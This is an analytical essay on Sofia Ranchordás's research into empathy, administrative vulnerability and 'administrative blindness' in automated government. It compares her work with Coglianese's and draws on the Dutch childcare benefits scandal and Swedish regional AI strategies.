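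Some courts already show some empathy towards people who miss deadlines. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled for a mentally ill Korean War veteran who had missed a 120-day deadline by 15 days. The Dutch Council of State, long strict about deadlines, accepted in 2020 that special circumstances can excuse a late appeal by someone who relies on a government portal. In that case, the authority had published a building permit under an inconspicuous tab called "Other Information". France went further in 2018 and recognised a right to make a mistake once, although Ranchordás warns that this right may promise too much.

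Most of these measures concern procedure and may not settle how much the cleaner has to repay. A second hearing could establish that she made an honest mistake worth €180. If the law still required her to return €3,600, the official would need the power to reduce the debt. Ranchordás doesn't say clearly whether the duty to forgive includes that power. Such a rule was the larger problem for the Dutch parents, and parliament would probably have to change it.

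### Forgiveness and equal treatment

Lawyers have good reasons to be wary of empathy. An official may feel it for a claimant from a similar background but not for others, so two people who make the same mistake may unpredictably get different decisions. More discretion also makes favouritism and corruption easier, which administrative lawyers have spent decades trying to prevent.

Ranchordás replies that she is not asking for individualized justice or regular exceptions. By empathy she means understanding a situation from several points of view, which is a way of thinking and a skill that officials can practise. She also relies on a study of officials who deal directly with the public, which found that empathy affected their decisions, but that the effect depended partly on the limits of their powers, so clearer rules could steer it. It also found that their empathy often depended on the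 citizen's attitude. This is less reassuring, since someone frightened or angry about losing an income may not make a good impression.

Her reply works well for the first stage, because a clearer form or a helpline that answers is available to everyone, and no official has to decide who deserves it. It works less well for the second stage, where she writes that authorities can judge exceptional circumstances only "on a case-by-case basis", which is hard to distinguish from individualized justice.

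Ring saw the same difficulty. Her review, in a journal subtitled "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", is sympathetic, but she thought it unclear whether Ranchordás's balance between forgiveness and legal certainty could be achieved. She suggested writing more forgiveness into the rules in advance, for instance through a right of appeal for listed kinds of hardship. A rule could give anyone caring for a child in hospital another 30 days, and an official would then only have to check the dates. This would be more predictable, but it wouldn't help people whose hardship wasn't listed.

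The Dutch compensation scheme offers some evidence on both sides. Its full assessment gives each parent a personal case handler, who writes down the parent's own account. About 14,740 parents, roughly a third of all those recognised as victims, were recognised only after this assessment, because a quick first check had not identified them. The Ministerie van Financiën notes that the full assessment allows more time, information and room for the parent's story. This supports Ranchordás's view that authorities reach different decisions when they listen.

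Yet many of the scheme's decisions may have been too generous. At least 20,000 parents received compensation without being victims, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on internal documents and seven closely involved sources and is summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, this would have cost at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry won't ask for the money back and that the mistaken awards helped to delay support for real victims. Some of the 14,740 may be among the parents wrongly compensated. Compensating victims differs from forgiving a mistake on a form, but both need a reliable way to tell who qualifies, and Ranchordás leaves much of that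 to future guidance.

### Coglianese and the right to human empathy

Cary Coglianese is more hopeful about automation. He directs the Penn Program on Regulation, where Ranchordás was later a visiting scholar, and argued in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021) that American administrative law can already accommodate automation. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, only show that it measures accurately. In his view, an agency could justify a machine-learning system in much the same way, by explaining its purpose and general design and showing that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

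He also points out that human decisions can be arbitrary. In one American office that heard disability claims, some judges granted fewer than 10 per cent and others more than 90 per cent, so a claimant there might well prefer a consistent machine.

MiDAS doesn't refute this, because Coglianese defends only responsible automation, meaning systems that an agency has properly tested and keeps auditing. He suggests that before an agency abandons its old process, officials should use it to decide a random sample of the cases the automated system handles, so the agency can compare the results. This test would very likely have exposed the faults in MiDAS. His argument therefore has little bearing on agencies that skip the testing, which are the ones Ranchordás worries about most.

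Coglianese expects a well-automated government to lack empathy. He warns against overstating how empathetic human bureaucracies are now, but he thinks that people facing serious decisions need someone to listen to them. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the interests at stake, the chance of reducing errors and the cost to the government. Automation does well on errors and costs, but the test does not consider whether the person is heard. He therefore proposes that courts consider a "right to human empathy" rather than a right to a human decision, since the latter could bring back all the flaws of human judgment. Automation might even help government show more empathy, since federal employees spend only about 2 per cent of their time communicating with people outside their agencies and could spend more if software did the paperwork.

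Ranchordás often cites Coglianese and agrees that existing legal principles can meet many of the challenges of automation. They differ mainly on the purpose of listening to people. Coglianese wants human contact to supplement an automated decision that he expects to be accurate, partly because people accept decisions more readily when government treats them with concern. Ranchordás also sees it as a way to find out whether the decision is wrong. His proposal would give the cleaner someone to talk to about the €3,600 and some help in dealing with it, while hers would also require the authority to look into the swapped digits.

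## Administrative blindness and vulnerability

Ranchordás (2020), in the blog column *Administrative Vulnerability and Digital Technology*, had already named the problem faced by people like the cleaner. She defined administrative vulnerability as a full or partial inability to exercise rights before public authorities and to take part in public life on equal terms. Its causes can be external, such as poverty, or personal, such as stress or illiteracy. She admitted that researchers knew very little about who becomes vulnerable, when, and what makes them ask for help. In 2022 she won two grants to study these questions.

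### Two grants and two teams

According to the University of Groningen, Ranchordás's Vidi grant from the Dutch Research Council was worth €800,000 and paid for her own research group. The group is now at Tilburg and includes the doctoral candidates Anne Spijkstra and Malou Beck, according to Tilburg University's *Vulnerability in the Digital Administrative State*. The group aims to identify the causes and types of administrative vulnerability and determine how administrative law should change. It plans to gather some of its evidence from organisations that work with people in difficulty.

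The other grant came from WASP-HS, a Swedish programme of the Wallenberg Foundation for research on AI and society. It provided 8.5 million Swedish kronor (about €754,000) for a project at Lund and for Ranchordás's visiting professorship there. She leads the project with Jannice Käll, a sociologist of law, and the team also includes researchers in law, technology and communication. Its doctoral candidates have included Timothy York, Embla Helle Nerland and Ellinor Blom Lussi. When the project began, Lund University announced that the team would interview NGOs, authorities and ombudsmen, map the groups most at risk and propose new rules or policies.

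On her Lund University profile, Ranchordás treats the two grants as funding one project, "Administrative Vulnerability", which runs from 2023 to 2028. It has almost two years left, and most of what she has published from it so far is theory and legal analysis.

### Two kinds of invisibility

Ranchordás's book chapter *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (2024) describes how government and citizens lose sight of each other. Government becomes invisible to citizens when it closes its counters and withdraws its paper forms. People could once take a letter they didn't understand to a counter, where an official might explain it and mention that they had six weeks to object. Without the counter, people have to already know that they can object.

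Citizens also become invisible to government, because authorities see data instead of people with rights who sometimes make mistakes. Ranchordás is most concerned about systems that predict people's behaviour from the groups they belong to.

Suppose a benefits office finds that 3 per cent of lone parents have made a wrong claim in the past, against 2 per cent of other claimants. If it then checks all 10,000 lone parents on its books and nobody else, it will find about 300 wrong claims and investigate about 9,700 people who did nothing wrong. That year's records will show wrong claims only by lone parents, so the group will look even more suspect next time. Even though the office scrutinises lone parents closely as a risk, they may still find nobody to talk to when they want to contest a decision.

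Ranchordás acknowledges that automation can reduce inconsistency and mistakes where officials need little discretion, and that most public authorities prefer simple rule-based systems to machine learning. This limits her claim that administrative law is moving from responding to people towards predicting what they will do. The claim fits fraud control much better than child benefit, which a program can calculate from the number of children without predicting anything.

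Her remedies in the chapter also differ from those in her 2022 article on empathy, relying more on how governments design and check their systems. In the article, she wanted authorities to excuse some missed deadlines and sometimes reverse the burden of proof. In the chapter, she calls a broad turn to individual exceptions "problematic and unrealistic" because it would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law. This isn't a reversal, since she had never asked for exceptions to be routine.

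For this she draws on digital constitutionalism, a field that studies how constitutional values such as human rights and the rule of law can limit power in a digital society, including the power of technology companies. She proposes that governments assess how digital systems affect human rights and public values, including the effects on people who cannot use the technology. These assessments might be compulsory in many situations.

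She also makes a "first appeal" for a right to human contact, much like the meaningful contact she asked for in 2022. She leaves the details to later work, so it is not yet clear which decisions would trigger the right or what a court could do if an authority ignored it.

Her most concrete suggestion is that authorities verify an automated result with different software or a separate investigation. This would catch a faulty calculation, but not a wrong income figure if both programs took it from the same database. The second check would therefore need its own source of information, such as a phone call to the claimant.

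### The average citizen

Ranchordás named this problem "administrative blindness" in her inaugural address at Tilburg on 26 April 2024, *Staat der blinden, staat der zienden* (Dutch for "State of the blind, state of the sighted"). She uses the term for rules, procedures and policies that overlook people who do not fit the image of the average citizen.

The average citizen in this image is a middle-aged man with a settled home life and regular work. His income and education are average, and he reads, writes and uses a computer about as well as most people. He knows his obligations and can exercise his rights with little or no help, so government can automate its services without causing him trouble. Ranchordás traces the image to 1950s stereotypes, according to Tilburg University, and argues that such a person does not exist.

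Few people may fit the image even if each part of it is common. If 80 per cent of adults had each of five attributes (a steady job, a stable household, good health, sufficient literacy and sufficient digital skills), only about 33 per cent would have all five, assuming the attributes were unrelated. In reality they tend to go together, so the share would be higher, but a service that requires all five would still exclude many more people than the 20 per cent who lack any given one.

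The evidence that lawmakers have this average citizen in mind is indirect. EU consumer law has a legal standard of the "average consumer", but, as Ranchordás noted in her chapter, the average citizen is not a legal term. She infers what this citizen is like from what rules and websites require people to do without help. The inference is reasonable for a portal with no telephone number, but weaker as an account of what legislators believed, since they may know that people differ and still choose the cheaper design.

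Authorities may overlook people outside the image, such as someone with limited literacy who never applies for a benefit. They may also notice such people as deviations from the norm and use risk profiles that mark them as possible fraudsters, as happened in the childcare benefits scandal. Helping the first group may require authorities to look for people more actively, but the second group's problem is unwarranted scrutiny.

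Ranchordás also questioned the usual call for a "human" in automated decision-making. The EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act both require human intervention in some cases, and in 2024 the Dutch government was consulting on a bill to improve citizens' procedural position. She objected that participants in these debates rarely ask who the human or the citizen is.

She therefore wants researchers to study the citizen in administrative law from diverse perspectives, including the relationship between gender and regulation. She also proposes making help available to everyone by default, for example in a "citizen shop" where anyone can walk in and get help without having to prove a disability or describe a divorce. A citizen shop costs more than a website, and people in serious difficulty could have to queue behind those who merely prefer a counter. The queue may not be much of a problem,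 though, because people who manage well online have little reason to go.

Her third proposal, the least developed of the three, is to use AI and virtual reality to help officials understand that setbacks are normal. A cheaper method exists in Bangladesh, where senior officials act as "mystery shoppers", using public services outside their own field without any privileges. Beck and Ranchordas (2024), in *Empathy as a Public Value*, call that programme successful but give no figures on whether citizens were treated better afterwards. Virtual reality would also need to be tested for its effect on how citizens are treated, since an official may find a simulation moving and still have no power to extend a deadline.

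### Is vulnerability part of being human?

In her 2022 article on empathy, Ranchordás drew on Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist who regards vulnerability as part of the human condition. In her inaugural address, she argued instead that vulnerability is "a social construct" and that nobody is inherently vulnerable. She continued to use both ideas after the address.

On 25 July 2024 the *Tilburg Law Review* published a special issue on vulnerability in Dutch administrative law. Its introduction, *Kwetsbaarheid in het bestuursrecht* (Ranchordás, Spijkstra and Wolswinkel, 2024), describes vulnerability as "primarily a social construct" and not necessarily inherent to individuals. Ranchordás also wrote a paper on empathy, dated 26 July 2024, with her doctoral candidate Malou Beck as first author. Its abstract states that "vulnerability is inherent to the human condition".

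The two views are mostly compatible if one separates a misfortune from its legal consequences. Anyone can break a hip, and no legislature can prevent that. But when someone loses a housing allowance after two weeks in hospital, the cause is a deadline, which the authority or parliament can change. As Beck and Ranchordás explain, Fineman holds both that everyone is constantly exposed to harm and that institutions turn people's differences into disadvantages.

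The claim that no one is inherently vulnerable goes too far. A man with advanced dementia could not contest a tax assessment even if the form were perfect. The law determines whether someone can act for him, and so how much the illness disadvantages him, but it didn't cause the illness. Calling vulnerability "primarily a social construct" is more defensible, and it fits Ranchordás's 2020 column, in which she counted illiteracy and psychological conditions among the causes.

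The two ideas still lead lawyers to different conclusions. If vulnerability is universal, the state should offer support to everyone without making people prove that they belong to a recognised group. This is an argument for the citizen shop. Critics of Fineman, whom Beck and Ranchordás cite, object that the idea is hard to apply, can encourage paternalism and gives too little weight to autonomy. Universal vulnerability also doesn't help a municipality with two caseworkers and 300 people waiting decide whom to help first, because all 300 are vulnerable in Fineman's sense.

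If vulnerability is a social construct, lawyers should look for the rule or procedure that produces it. They might shorten a form, remove a penalty or hold an authority responsible for a biased risk profile. This approach gives parliament and the courts something definite to correct. Its weakness is that an authority could improve the form and consider its duty done, although some people would still need a person's help to fill it in.

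Beck and Ranchordás draw on other theorists to try to combine these ideas. Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes inherent from situational vulnerability, and treats harm from prejudice or oppression as a special form of the latter. Florencia Luna sees vulnerability as layers that can add up or offset each other. A well-off man going through a bureaucratic divorce may have several hidden layers, while someone with a learning disability may manage well because a partner helps.

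Luna's approach is probably the most useful for deciding individual cases, because it looks at circumstances rather than group membership. But an authority could detect layers of vulnerability such as loneliness or poor mental health only by collecting very personal information, and Ranchordás already objects to how much data governments hold. The safest way to apply the idea may be to let people volunteer this information when they ask for help, though this again depends on their having someone to ask.

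The same paper makes a more modest case for empathy than her 2022 article did. Beck and Ranchordás write that people may feel "seen and heard" even if the decision stays the same, since empathy concerns the experience more than the outcome. Their example is the Dutch Research Council, which for years told unsuccessful applicants, in effect, that if their number was missing from a list, they had not been selected.

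This brings Ranchordás closer to Coglianese, who wants human contact mainly as a supplement to accurate decisions. Yet elsewhere in the paper she and Beck call empathy a crucial tool for securing equitable outcomes, and those outcomes require changing some decisions. A better letter may be enough for a researcher whose application was rightly rejected, but plainly not for a parent wrongly accused of fraud.

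### Vulnerability in Dutch law

The 2024 special issue was part of the first stage of the Vidi project, which was to develop a legal view of administrative vulnerability. Its 11 articles cover fields where lawyers often discuss vulnerable citizens, such as social security, youth law and migration, and others where they seldom do, such as education and digital identity. The editors compare a poor claimant with a wealthy, highly educated parent looking for suitable schooling for a child with behavioural problems. Both may depend on an authority whose procedures they cannot handle alone.

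The range of fields is useful because the legal problems differ. In *Administrative vulnerability in government information law* (2024), people are vulnerable because they lack information. They have a right to obtain government documents but find it hard to exercise, and without the documents they cannot scrutinise the authorities. *The 'Social Domain' as a Pillar of Human-Centric Administrative Law* (2024) deals with the transfer of youth care and social support to Dutch municipalities, a reform meant to make people arrange more of their own help. This expectation of self-reliance came from a political choice about care, and a better website would do little to change it.

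Barkhuysen and van Emmerik (2024) ask whether the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights might oblige authorities to inform citizens more actively about certain provisions. Such a duty would be easier to enforce in court than a general duty of empathy, because a judge can establish whether the authority sent the information.

### Regional AI strategies in Sweden

Sweden is a demanding test for ideas that Ranchordás developed largely from Dutch and American scandals, because its welfare state has a reputation for solidarity. In her Leiden lecture of 29 January 2026, she presented a study she conducted with Ellinor Blom Lussi on the AI strategies that Swedish regions have adopted for their public services. They examined how the strategies represent citizens and turn their needs, vulnerabilities and rights into questions of data.

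They found that citizens were marginal in the strategies, according to Leiden University. Efficiency, rationality and individual responsibility had taken priority over solidarity, diversity and empathy. Ranchordás attributed this to developments that began well before the current interest in AI, including management reforms modelled on business, political stories about welfare fraud and the growing use of data.

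Leiden University's account does not specify how many regions the study covered or how the researchers classified what they read, and no full version appears to have come out yet. The classification matters because policy goals can be ambiguous. For example, Sweden's national AI strategy of February 2026 aims for the country to lead the world in using AI for "cost-efficiency, quality and service in public administration", according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden's AI strategy in five minutes* (2026). One reader could count this as a goal about efficiency and another as a promise of better service to citizens.

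Researchers cannot establish how the regions treat people just by reading their strategies. A region might barely mention patients in its strategy but ask 50 of them to test a new booking system. Researchers would also have to interview officials and users, look at complaints and observe the systems in use. To show that AI has changed the Swedish approach to social rights, they would need to compare the strategies with similar documents from before AI, which may have mentioned citizens just as rarely.

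The choice of regions also limits the finding. Swedish regions mainly run health care, while municipalities handle social assistance and national agencies pay most other benefits. Regional strategies are therefore a poor source of evidence on fraud control, which is central to Ranchordás's explanation.

Blom Lussi (2026), in *Automated welfare surveillance in the datafied welfare state*, examines the thinking behind the Swedish Payments Agency, a new authority that is to analyse data from across the welfare system to prevent and detect incorrect payments. She argues that using data to predict citizens' behaviour changes both the concept of welfare and how it is organised.

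The Lund team has also begun to look at the officials who work with these systems. For a conference on 4 June 2026, announced in Lund University's *The Datafied Citizen*, it invited papers on how chatbots and language models change contact with welfare authorities, including the greater digital skills that caseworkers now need. Even an empathetic caseworker can't explain to a claimant why a system marked a claim as suspect without understanding the reason.

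Research on actual use may come from the AI Welfare State, the second Swedish project Ranchordás works on. It is one of five research clusters funded by WASP-HS and is coordinated by Södertörn University, according to Karlstad University's *Research cluster The AI Welfare State*. Separate parts of the cluster cover how people imagine AI in welfare, governance, and practices. The cluster also plans to study how citizens understand and feel about AI in welfare services, which researchers cannot learn from the regional strategies.
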